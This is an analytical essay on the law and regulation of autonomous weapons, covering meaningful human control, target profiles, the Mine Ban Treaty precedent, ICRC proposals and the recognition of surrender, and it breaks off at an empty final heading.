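Crootof's deeper worry is that strict conditions would get people killed. Defensive weapons can detect and engage an incoming threat, possibly before anyone knows it exists, so requiring a person to take an active mental part in the attack could leave troops exposed. She has the same worry when she compares a precision-guided munition with a piloted bomber. The bomber fits the committee's conditions better because its pilot could see more of the target area and turn back. But the munition puts no crew at risk, and because it is accurate the attacker can use less explosive force, which tends to spare civilians. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons may bring similar gains.

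She calls her minimum of distinction, proportionality and precautions an "interpretive floor". States may interpret meaningful human control as they like, so long as their interpretation does not conflict with these rules or make them harder to satisfy. Control can add to the rules, for instance because an operator with more control is more likely to be able to take precautions.

Crootof accepts a vague standard. She compares it with the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which settles extreme cases and leaves room for honest disagreement about the rest. When campaigners argued that this ban already covered anti-personnel mines, the United States replied that self-destructing and self-deactivating mines were not inherently unlawful. She expects states to work out what control means in a similar way, by applying the standard when they review new weapons.

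Her criticism of the 2014 conditions is convincing, but it shows that they are too strict more than that they cover too many attacks. If states applied the conditions only to attacks on people, useful weapons such as missile interceptors would be exempt. The conditions would still be unworkable for other weapons, because a crew shelling an infantry trench cannot recall its shells and a soldier cannot recall a bullet.

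The comparison between the munition and the bomber also gives no evidence about whether a weapon that chooses its own aim point would be safer or more dangerous than the munition. The munition is safer than the bomber because it hits the point that somebody chose.

Crootof's floor is slightly stricter than the three rules she builds it from. Distinction and proportionality protect civilians, while the safety of the attacker's own troops counts only indirectly, for example in judging which precautions are feasible. But she rejects any definition of control that increases the danger to people, and she counts soldiers alongside civilians. She does not say what to do about a form of control that saves civilians but endangers the soldiers who exercise it.

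### Matching the level of control to the target

Supporters of human control over every attack need not demand the same control over each one. Crootof herself asks whether the standard should be different in cyberspace, where a defence may have to respond too fast for anyone to approve each step. American delegates wrote in 2018 that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context.

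Two members of the robot arms control committee, Amoroso and Tamburrini, later worked out a graded scheme. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the committee, they argued that human control has three functions. It should keep a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm, ensure that someone can be held responsible for violations, and ensure that a moral agent makes any decision that affects people's "life, physical integrity and property". The last function comes from the argument from dignity, and the word "property" extends it to objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not explain why a machine's decision to destroy an unoccupied lorry would offend its owner's dignity.

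*Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter statement of the scheme, argued that the requirement of meaningful human control was still "little more than an empty box", and that people who tried to define it usually looked for one formula to cover all weapons. In its view, such formulas were either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government's was too loose because it placed control in the planning of an attack and left the weapon unrestrained after launch. A strict rule for all weapons could ban some whose legality nobody had disputed, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets.

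Amoroso and Tamburrini instead proposed if-then rules that choose among five levels of human control, which they adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The level depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. What it is for includes whether it defends or attacks, whether people chose its targets in advance, and whether it will strike people, occupied objects or empty ones. Where it operates includes whether civilians, civilian objects or friendly forces are nearby. How it works includes whether it loiters in search of targets, learns or moves in a swarm.

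| Level | Who does what | Where the scheme accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, by default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere, by default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Attacks on targets that people chose at the planning stage; attacks in settings without civilians, such as some deserts and areas of the high seas |
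| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort | Purely defensive weapons |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined at activation | Nowhere, unless the area and time are so narrow that people have in effect chosen the targets |

Levels 3 and 4 are exceptions that apply only if states have agreed on them internationally. A weapon that loiters, learns or swarms is harder to predict, which is a reason to use level 1 or 2.

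Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules for defensive weapons depend on the target. In 2019 they allowed level 4 for any weapon with only defensive functions, but put a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, which can fire at people, under level 3. They later limited the level 4 exception to defensive weapons that attack only objects. A gun that shoots down shells above a base could then select its own targets under supervision. If the same gun fired at people running towards the fence, a person would have to approve each target where there were no civilians, and choose the targets elsewhere.

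Weapons aimed at objects also need human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two uses of anti-tank missiles. In one, an operator identifies a column of tanks and fires a salvo, and the missiles coordinate to avoid all hitting the same tank. The operator does not choose which tank each missile hits, but the order is so specific that they count this as level 1, where a person selects the target. In the other, an operator draws a box on a map and a Brimstone missile searches it for vehicles. The operator has to believe there are tanks in the box, or the missile is wasted, but nobody has chosen the tank it hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and advise against making an exception for it, so a person would have to select the target.

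The scheme answers most of Crootof's examples. Shells and precision-guided munitions pass at level 1, because a person selects their targets and level 1 does not require anyone to call them back. Interceptors pass at level 4, but level 4 may not involve much control over them. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defensive systems may have to react faster than people can follow, and suggest displays that colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. If the operator has no time to use her veto, the weapon is acceptable mainly because it shoots only at missiles, and supporters of the two-tier scope would probably give the same reason.

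The scheme is also oddly strict about attacks on unstaffed objects outside defence. Suppose an army discovers an unstaffed radar in an uninhabited desert during an operation. A weapon could attack the radar at level 3, which is also the minimum for attacking soldiers there, and states would have to agree on another exception to allow less human control. Yet there are no civilians to protect and no life for a moral agent to weigh. Accountability is the main remaining reason for the requirement, and limits on the weapon's area and search time might secure it just as well.

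### Control before the weapon is launched

All of these proposals concentrate on the moments around the use of a weapon, and the example of the F-16 pilot suggests this is too narrow. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) gives a fuller account, describing the six phases in which NATO selects and attacks targets. She based it on research for the Dutch defence and foreign ministries that included targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

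Suppose that NATO is considering an oil refinery, one of her examples. The North Atlantic Council, where the member states are represented, first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences, supply depots or political leaders. The process then runs as follows:

1. The commander of the operation turns the political aims into military objectives.
2. Analysts study the refinery, which can take months. A bomb in the wrong place could start a large fire and endanger the population. They check the intelligence and ask whether an attack would be lawful, and the commander decides whether to add the refinery to the list of approved targets.
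3. Specialists match a weapon to the target, which need not be a lethal one, and estimate the civilian harm.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the attack to a part of the force.
5. That force plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Analysts assess the results and use them to adjust the objectives.

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually focus on the fifth phase of NATO's targeting process. Ekelhof argues that people do most of the target selection in the second phase, before anyone has launched a weapon. The process is much the same for a refinery as for a general. For a planned attack on a known target, it therefore makes little practical difference whether human control is required for every attack or only for attacks on people, because NATO's procedures already put people in charge of selecting both kinds of target.

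Human control over each attack matters more when the weapon has to find its target. Commanders may have approved the enemy's tanks as a category, but nobody has vetted the particular tank that a searching missile will strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini objected to the Dutch position for this reason. They accepted control through planning for known targets that can be mapped, but not for targets that turn up during an operation, because conditions can change after launch. The ICRC told CCW delegates in 2019 that such control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what IHL requires.

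Ekelhof also excluded weapons used in self-defence from her analysis, because an incoming missile leaves no time for an elaborate targeting process. Her account therefore cannot establish how much control interceptors need, and interceptors are one of the main reasons states resist a requirement that covers all targets.

Software can also weaken human control over a planned attack long before anyone uses a weapon. When Ekelhof wrote, analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the video that military drones collected, and the US Department of Defense had set up Project Maven to automate part of the work. She warned that the way a program labels and filters such data can influence which targets reach the approved list. If a program labels a warehouse as an arms depot and a hurried board accepts the label, people have lost some control over the attack, even if a pilot drops the bomb. The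 all-targets scope would cover this attack, provided that states understood control to include selecting targets, but the persons-only scope would not, since the target is a building.

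## When an attack on an object is also an attack on people

A warehouse that a program labels an arms depot probably has people working in it. Some would call a strike on it an attack on a building, and others an attack on the workers. Any rule that treats people and objects differently needs a test for such cases. The persons-only scope needs one to decide which attacks require human control, and the two-tier scope needs one to decide which attacks to ban. The all-targets scope needs no test, but Human Rights Watch, which asks for human control over every attack, still needs one for its additional ban on weapons that target people.

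### How a target profile works

Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (Article 36, August 2019) explains how autonomous weapons change what a commander chooses. With a howitzer or an ordinary bomb, she chooses a place and a time because she believes the target will be there. With an autonomous weapon, she chooses a type of thing, and the area and period in which the weapon may search for it. The weapon fires when and where its sensor readings match the target profile. Many landmines use weight as their profile, some anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source, and some torpedoes use sound.

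A mine is the simplest case. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, a weight of more than 10 kilograms compresses a spring and the mine explodes. The makers intended it for enemy soldiers, but it detects only pressure, so a child, a goat or a lorry can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, which rules out almost everyone on foot. Apart from the anti-vehicle mine's larger explosive charge, the main difference between the two weapons is the weight needed to set them off.

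Moyes drew attention to the gap between what designers intend a weapon to hit and what matches its profile. The gap is small for a weapon that responds to the recorded sound of particular enemy ships, and large for an anti-personnel mine. The people who die may be a different group again, because a weapon that detects an engine also kills the driver. One can therefore sort attacks in three ways:

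- Under the design test, an attack is on people if the makers of the weapon designed it to attack people.
- Under the trigger test, an attack is on people if a person, or a reading that stands for a person, sets the weapon off.
- Under the casualty test, an attack is on people if the attacker can foresee that it will kill somebody, whatever sets the weapon off.

The table applies the tests to six attacks. In each, an autonomous weapon makes the final selection.

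| Target | Design test | Trigger test | Casualty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Object | Object (its speed and radar return) | Object |
| Unstaffed radar | Object | Object (its own signals) | Object, if nobody is nearby |
| Crewed tank | Object | Object (its engine heat or shape) | People (the crew) |
| Fighter on a motorcycle | Object, if the makers had vehicles in mind | Object if the profile is engine heat; people if it includes the rider's outline | People (the rider) |
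| House with fighters inside | Object, if the makers had buildings in mind | Object, unless the sensors look for signs of occupants | People (the fighters and anyone with them) |
| Person identified by a carried rifle | Disputed | Disputed | People |

The tests give the same result for the missile and the radar, but can give different results for the other four. One way to apply the trigger test is to imagine the same object without the people. A weapon that looks for hot engines would still fire at a tank whose crew had fled with the engine running, so the trigger is an object. A weapon that looks for the outline of a motorcycle and rider would not fire at a parked motorcycle, so its profile partly represents a person. The same is true of a weapon that attacks a house only if it detects body heat or telephone signals inside.

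The design test is practical because an army can apply it once, when it buys the weapon. The German army came close to adopting it in a position paper of October 2019, described in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a note by Maya Brehm. The position paper raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons "primarily intended" for use against people. It excluded multipurpose weapons and those intended mainly for use against objects such as projectiles, aircraft, tanks and ships. A drone that carried one profile for vehicles and another for soldiers could therefore fall outside those concerns. Even a single-purpose weapon's purpose may change, as UNIDIR warned in 2014.

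### The crew of the tank

Most military vehicles have people inside. If the test is whether an attack kills people, the persons-only scope covers most attacks on vehicles, including those with the sensor-fused munitions and Brimstone missiles that armies already have. It would also cover attacks on warships and crewed aircraft. The attacks that remained exempt would mainly be those on missiles, drones and unattended equipment. A government that favours the persons-only scope because it wants to exempt anti-tank weapons would lose its reason to support that scope.

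The trigger test does not restrict those weapons, even when their strikes kill people. Suppose a Brimstone missile searches an area and strikes a tank that nobody has picked out. The crew die without anyone having decided to kill them in particular, which is what the argument from dignity objects to. The control requirement would protect an infantryman walking beside the tank, but not if he climbed in.

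Moyes can accept this result because he objects to profiles of people. Opposing them, he writes, is "not the same as arguing against harm to people as an outcome". The missile does not profile the tank's crew, so on his view it does not wrong them in that way. Moyes (2019) restated this position later that year, writing that Article 36 supports a ban on all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. But he also wants limits on the time and area of every autonomous attack, so the tank crew would still benefit from some human control. Under the persons-only scope they would not, because only the duties in existing law would apply.

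A second defence of the trigger test is that an object's legal status is more stable than a person's. The ICRC's 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* points out that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might carry out will be lawful. This is easier for a tank, which will almost certainly still be a military objective when the weapon detects it, than for a person, who may by then be surrendering or wounded. The defence is sound for civilians but weaker for the crew, who can also surrender. A weapon that recognises only the heat of the engine will not detect that they have opened the hatch and raised their hands.

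Another reason concerns drafting. A lawyer can examine a weapon's target profile before an army uses it, but nobody can tell from a missile who will be in the vehicle it hits.

A defender of the casualty test would accept the wide coverage. If the reason for human control is that a machine should not determine who dies, it is hard to see why it should matter that the people are behind armour. Heyns's 2014 formula, control over each "potentially deadly attack", points in this direction. The test would still exempt missile interceptors, whose speed makes human control hardest to arrange. It would also let a state require less control over a strike on a tank than over one on a platoon, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control do.

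The casualty test works less well for a ban. The same missile may hit a crewed tank today and an abandoned one tomorrow, and a treaty that banned autonomous attacks likely to kill people would ban most uses of autonomous anti-tank weapons. The two-tier scope is meant to permit such weapons within limits, so it has to rely on the design or the trigger instead. The test also depends on what the attacker knows. If an engineer is repairing a radar, a strike on it is also an attack on a person, but a commander who has sent a weapon to search a province for radars may not know he is there, and would have to presume that somebody might be.

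Brehm, by contrast, saw the deaths of people inside objects as a reason to regulate attacks on objects too. She quoted the ICRC's observation that anti-materiel weapons can kill people in or near buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft, but she did not propose reclassifying such attacks as attacks on people. Instead, she supported a ban on autonomous attacks on people and rules for other autonomous attacks. She wrote that many of the objections to targeting people also apply to weapons aimed at objects, although such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

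### Canning and the rifle

The case of the rifle comes from a real proposal by John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. His 2006 slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, suggested that machines should target machines and people should target people. American practice required an operator for each armed unmanned vehicle, to avoid killing someone by accident, and Canning thought this would make large numbers of such vehicles unaffordable. He therefore proposed that armed machines identify and destroy the enemy's weapons by themselves, and that an operator take over by remote control when a commander needed to attack a person.

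Canning argued that existing weapons had set the precedent. Phalanx shoots at missiles, and the CAPTOR mine released a torpedo at submarines but ignored surface ships. He said such weapons target "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". But a submarine has dozens of crew on board, and he acknowledged that people might die "as a secondary consequence". In effect, he applied the trigger test and set the casualties aside.

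He also compared anti-personnel mines, which most of the world was giving up, with anti-tank mines, which had caused less debate. The comparison does not help his argument much, because he said the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay lethal for decades, and anti-tank mines can too.

His principle is weakest for small arms. One of his slides quotes Major R. Craig Burton, a US Air Force lawyer, who said that in many situations the military could target the person holding a gun or the gun itself, and "legally there's no difference". According to The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007), a robot could decide by itself to destroy a Kalashnikov, and the death of the person holding it would count as collateral damage. If that person is a combatant, the law protects him even less, because his death does not enter the proportionality calculation.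 The commander would need nobody's approval to select him, because the target is the rifle, and would not have to weigh his death as incidental harm.

Canning answered that the enemy would have a choice. The machine would warn him that it was about to attack his weapon, perhaps use a non-lethal device to drive him away from it, and then destroy it. The Register thought this might work for tanks and artillery but less well for rifles. A fighter who is running, deaf or unable to understand the warning will not put his rifle down in time. The proposal also assumes that a person with a rifle is a lawful target. Brehm objected that detecting a firearm is not enough to establish this, even when the weapon system also has data on the person's clothing, gestures, height and location.

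Under the trigger test, whether an attack counts as an attack on people depends on how the designers write the target profile. If the profile describes a rifle at shoulder height moving at walking pace, it describes a person carrying a rifle. If it describes only the shape of a rifle, the weapon would also fire at rifles in a rack, and its makers could say with some justification that it targets objects. But an army that used such a weapon against infantry would still be using it to kill people.

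### The landmine precedent

States have already written a legal test of this kind, because they wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and keep anti-vehicle mines. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* reproduces the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition, which covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and powerful enough to disable, wound or kill someone. A 1996 CCW protocol had said "primarily designed", but the 1997 negotiators dropped "primarily", which had made it easier for a government to argue that a mine had some other main purpose.

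The definition combines the design and trigger tests, since it depends on what the designers meant to set the mine off. Harm to people is necessary but not sufficient. An anti-vehicle mine that blows up a bus is not an anti-personnel mine, even if it kills everybody on board.

An anti-handling device protects an anti-vehicle mine by making it explode when somebody tries to move or disarm it. Because a person sets it off, a strict trigger test would make the mine an anti-personnel one. To prevent this, the negotiators added a sentence under which mines designed for vehicles do not become anti-personnel mines "as a result of being so equipped".

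The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called that sentence "the major weakness in the treaty" during the negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002). It feared that many of these mines would work as anti-personnel mines in practice. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* lists tripwires, tilt rods, and sensors for light, sound and vibration among the devices. Unlike a deminer who knowingly lifts a mine, a farmer can walk into a tripwire without knowing that there is a mine.

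Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty argued for years over whether it bans anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off. The United Nations (2001) recorded that their committees had been discussing sensitive anti-vehicle mines since 1999, and that some states had destroyed types they considered as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006) reported that many parties, along with the ICRC and the landmine campaign, thought the treaty banned any mine that a person could set off by an "unintentional or innocent act", even if it was labelled an anti-vehicle mine. A small number of states disagreed. An ICRC table (2006) listed Australia among the states that accepted the broad reading, because Australian law distinguishes the two kinds of mine by how they function. Human Rights Watch (2007) was still worried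 about the differing interpretations ten years after the negotiations.

A statute published by the Department of Justice Canada covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be set off by a person, so a government cannot avoid the law by modifying an anti-vehicle mine to work that way. Armed groups do not publish the designs of their weapons. The ICRC noted confusion about which improvised explosive devices count as anti-personnel mines, partly because people use "improvised explosive device" for anything from a home-made mine to a bomb detonated by remote control.

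The precedent shows that states can apply a trigger test even while they disagree about weapons that are aimed at objects but that people can also set off. This disagreement will probably be harder to resolve for autonomous weapons. Anyone can test a mine's fuse by putting weights on it, but a profile that a program has learned from data may, as Moyes warned, match things for reasons that people cannot reconstruct. An army can also load a different profile before the next mission.

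### The ICRC's wording of August 2026

The draft report of the Group of Governmental Experts contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding one, borrowing from the Mine Ban Treaty. It would prohibit states from developing and using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The ban would apply "in all circumstances", whether a weapon is designed to work that way or merely used that way.

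The ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so it does not cover an attack on a crewed tank. The words "designed or used" close the gap left by the German army's paper. A drone with profiles for both vehicles and soldiers would be banned, as would a weapon designed for vehicles if an army adjusted it to fire at people. The words "in all circumstances" also rule out a compromise that Moyes had listed as a much weaker option, under which armies could use profiles of people in places from which they had effectively excluded civilians. A gun guarding a fenced strip would be illegal even if only enemy soldiers could reach the fence.

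The phrase about representation covers weapons that never detect a human body. For example, a drone that homes in on a particular phone responds to a signal, but its users chose that signal because it stands for the phone's owner.

How the ban applies is less clear when people match a profile by mistake. Suppose a munition designed to be triggered by engines sometimes fires at groups of people around a fire. Its makers did not design it to be triggered by people, but an army that knows about the fault and uses the munition near an enemy camp might be using it "in such a manner" that people will trigger it. Governments that interpret the Mine Ban Treaty by a weapon's effect would presumably say that the ban applies, and the others would disagree.

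The ICRC's reasons concern legal risk more than dignity. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL, including its protection of wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons. These reasons support a trigger test better than the argument from dignity does, because they concern mistakes in identifying people, and a weapon that looks for tanks need not identify anyone.

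A second proposed addition would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. This would settle several of the hard cases without anyone having to decide who is under attack. An autonomous weapon could not target the motorcycle, even by engine heat alone, because it is an ordinary civilian vehicle that a fighter is riding. The house would be off limits too, though a barracks might not be. The missile, the military radar and the tank would remain lawful targets, subject to the other rules.

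The rifle is the exception, because the ICRC counts enemy weapons among the objects that are generally military by nature. The second addition would therefore not stop a machine that targets rifles. Its legality would depend on whether a profile of a carried rifle "otherwise represents" the person carrying it. A profile that includes any sign of the carrier, such as height or movement, very probably does. If the profile describes only the rifle, Canning's argument is still available, and the drafters could rule it out by adding a reference to things that people wear or carry.

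## Distinction: identifying lawful targets among people and among objects

The two additions the ICRC proposed in August 2026 both rest largely on the rule of distinction. The rule protects the same people and objects whatever the weapon, but the weapon affects when someone must judge whether a target is lawful. A rifleman judges this as he fires, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon must do so when she activates it, for targets she has not seen and whose status may change before the weapon reaches them.

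### Lawful targets among people

Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, but a sensor cannot detect membership. A target profile would have to rely on signs of it, such as a uniform or a rifle. Both signs can mislead. Medics and chaplains, whom the law protects, wear the same uniform. Under Article 44 of Additional Protocol I, fighters who cannot set themselves apart from civilians are still combatants if they carry their arms openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it.

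Civilians are harder to judge, because their protection depends on what they are doing. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for himself, he keeps his protection. If he is stealing them for the enemy, the theft could look the same on any camera, but he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and an attacker may target him until he stops.

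Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because of capture, surrender, wounds or sickness. Someone who wants to surrender must express this clearly, and anyone protected by the article loses that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. An attacker must spare people he recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*.

No treaty lists the signs of surrender. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, report that many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant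 went forward with two soldiers to accept what he took to be their surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not.

Jasutis and colleagues also describe a problem in which forty enemy soldiers lay down their weapons 200 metres away and walk towards the opposing side. At fifty metres, twenty of them start to run. The runners may be attacking, or they may be fleeing fire from their own side, and it matters whether anybody told them to walk. If the context suggests a trick, soldiers may fire on the runners, but must spare the others if their intent to surrender is clear. An autonomous weapon's sensors could measure each man's speed but could not detect what instructions he had received.

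The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down his rifle may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it, and concludes that only people can reliably interpret such behaviour. That conclusion is probably too strong for the clearest cases, since a program can learn to recognise raised hands. It is more convincing for gestures whose meaning depends on what happened before, or for the gestures of a man incoherent with pain.

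Article 40 forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an adversary with this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that an army might break this rule without giving such an order. An army that released a swarm of weapons unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could expect it to strike many people who were already out of the fight. Shells cannot recognise surrender either, but a battery commander who learns that the enemy has given up can stop firing. The argument is therefore strongest against swarms that nobody can recall.

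Under article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian, but this rule is hard to turn into a setting on a weapon. Recognition programs usually express doubt as a score, and their designers or users choose the score at which the program reports a match. The Protocol does not specify this threshold. A higher threshold spares more civilians but misses more enemies, and whoever sets it decides in advance how much doubt is acceptable for everyone the weapon detects. The ICRC thinks a preset threshold cannot replace a person's judgment of whether the evidence in a particular situation justifies an attack.

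### Lawful targets among objects

The definition of a military objective, in article 52, has two parts: the object's contribution to military action and the advantage of attacking it. The advantage must exist in the circumstances at the time. An object can make its contribution in any of four ways:

- By nature, like a tank or a military radar. The ICRC also lists armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships.
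- By location, such as a hill that overlooks a battlefield.
- By purpose, which refers to the enemy's plans for the object. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross is an example.
- By use, such as a hotel that temporarily houses troops.

Even a tank must meet the second part of the definition. Destroying a rusted wreck or a tank in a museum would normally offer no military advantage.

An attacker can usually judge an object more easily than a person, because an object has no intentions and cannot surrender. The exception is an object targeted for its purpose, such as a bridge, because the attacker has to work out what the enemy intends to do with it.

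The presumption that applies in cases of doubt is narrower for objects than for people. It covers things normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, which the attacker must presume are not contributing to military action. Article 52 has no such presumption for a vehicle that looks like a tank, although the attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that it is one.

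### What can change between activation and strike

Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous attack begins. One could treat everything the weapon does after activation as a single attack, or say that each attack begins only when a target triggers the weapon. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack and that all of them begin at activation, the last moment when a person is sure to be able to judge them. It points to the 1996 CCW protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. A commander who judges the possible strikes in advance must also allow for changes she can reasonably foresee.

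A soldier can surrender in seconds, and objects that are military only by use can change status almost as fast. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried troops but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Suppose the enemy activates a weapon in the morning, while the bus is carrying soldiers, and the weapon's target profile matches the bus's shape and engine heat. By evening the bus is back on its usual route but still matches the profile, so the weapon strikes it while it is full of commuters.

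The ICRC gives two reasons for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. These objects do not usually go back to civilian use, and they are easier to distinguish from civilian objects. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile based on the sound, shape and direction of a military submarine. But a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over will also match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

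The limit, which the latest CCW draft omits, would have protected the bus, because nobody could lawfully have aimed an autonomous weapon at buses. But a weapon that complied with the limit could still mistakenly strike a bus that had never carried soldiers. The ICRC (2021) warned that cars or buses might trigger a weapon whose target profile is meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers. It therefore also proposes limits on where armies may use such weapons, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

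Military vehicles can also be hard to tell from one another. Armies have built ambulances on the hulls of armoured personnel carriers, so a target profile for the carrier may match an ambulance, which the law specially protects.

The limit would also leave autonomous weapons with little to attack in wars against armed groups, which often fight from pickup trucks because they have few tanks and no warships. An army could still attack the trucks with ordinary weapons. The ICRC could answer that autonomous weapons are particularly likely to mistake civilian vehicles for these trucks.

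### Surrender from inside a tank or a ship

Limiting autonomous weapons to tanks and warships does not protect the people inside them. Jasutis and colleagues write that a tank commander might signal surrender by turning the main gun away from the enemy and having the crew climb out. Aircrew have no agreed signal for surrender, but they can announce it by radio, jettison their weapons or lower the landing gear. Article 42 protects anyone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress, except airborne troops. A warship traditionally surrenders by hauling down its flag.

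All these signals depend on somebody watching or listening. A heat sensor cannot detect raised hands, and a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship's propellers will follow the ship whether or not the ship is flying a flag. The crew may not even know that a weapon is searching for them.

It is also unclear when a surrender takes legal effect. Under the American manual on the law of war, a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Suppose the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft cannot land to take them prisoner, so on the American view they are still lawful targets. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition, because article 41 protects anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, whether or not accepting the surrender is feasible.

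Neither reading gives much protection to a tank crew that surrenders to a weapon nobody is monitoring. Under the American reading, their surrender probably has no effect. Under the other, the law protects them as soon as they have clearly surrendered, but the weapon strikes anyway, and the commander can say she could not have recognised the surrender.

Anti-tank weapons that search for targets may stay in the air for hours, while a shell lands within a minute or two, so it is a weak defence of them to say that nobody can surrender to a shell in flight either. A better defence is that a tank crew can leave. Once the crew abandons the tank and gets clear, it is no longer part of the target, and destroying the tank may then harm nobody. An infantryman who drops his rifle still matches a profile of people, unless the weapon is designed to recognise surrender. This difference is a good reason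 to treat weapons that target people more strictly, but it assumes that the crew have some warning and somewhere to go. Sailors have lifeboats at best, and the crew of a submerged submarine can hardly leave at all.

Human supervision can make surrender possible again. Jasutis and colleagues describe Ukrainian drones with loudspeakers that fly over Russian positions and invite soldiers to surrender. Soldiers who accept contact a hotline, whose operators pass their details to special military units. People handle everything after the invitation. Similarly, a person monitoring an anti-tank missile could call off the strike after seeing the crew climb out of the tank, if the missile allows it.

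### How the mix of targets and civilians affects errors

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks whatever its sensor flags, and the sensor flags 95 per cent of true targets and 2 per cent of everything else. These figures are invented.

The first area contains 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. On average, the weapon attacks 9.5 tanks (0.95 × 10) and 4 civilian vehicles (0.02 × 200), so about 30 per cent of its attacks are wrong. The second area contains 20 fighters, all lawful targets, and 2,000 civilians. A weapon that attacks people there, with an equally good sensor, attacks 19 fighters and 40 civilians on average, so about 68 per cent of its attacks are wrong.

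The second result is worse because the second area has 100 civilians for every fighter, while the first has only 20 civilian vehicles for every tank. If *r* is the number of civilians, or civilian vehicles, per true target, the share of wrong attacks is 0.02*r* ÷ (0.02*r* + 0.95). As the table shows, the formula is the same whether the targets are people or objects.

| Area | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
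|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 200 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |
| 20 fighters, 400 civilians | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| 20 fighters, 2,000 civilians | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 20 tanks, 2,000 civilian vehicles | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 20 fighters, no civilians | 19 | 0 | 0% |

A weapon that searches for tanks on a road crowded with refugees' cars can therefore do as badly as one that searches for fighters in a town. A commander told that the sensor is 95 per cent reliable might mistakenly expect one attack in twenty to be wrong. Improving detection would barely help, because 67 per cent of the attacks in the second area would be wrong even if the sensor detected every fighter there. To bring the share of wrong attacks down to 5 per cent at the original detection rate, the designers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent in the second area, or to 0.25 per cent in the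 first.

The example probably understates the share of unlawful attacks by the weapon that attacks people. It gives both weapons the same error rates, although civilians look more like fighters than cars look like tanks. It also assumes that none of the fighters is wounded or surrendering. If four of the twenty were, and the sensor could not detect this, the share of unlawful attacks in the second area would rise to 74 per cent.

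A longer search also gives the weapon more chances to make mistakes. If the first weapon circled for hours and looked at each civilian vehicle five times, with an independent 2 per cent risk of error each time, it would attack about 19 of the 200 instead of 4. The real increase would be smaller, because a lorry that resembles a tank once will probably do so again.

The Protocol does not set an acceptable rate of error. But the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. By that standard, the attacks in both of the original areas are already unlawful.

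### Whether better sensors could outperform soldiers

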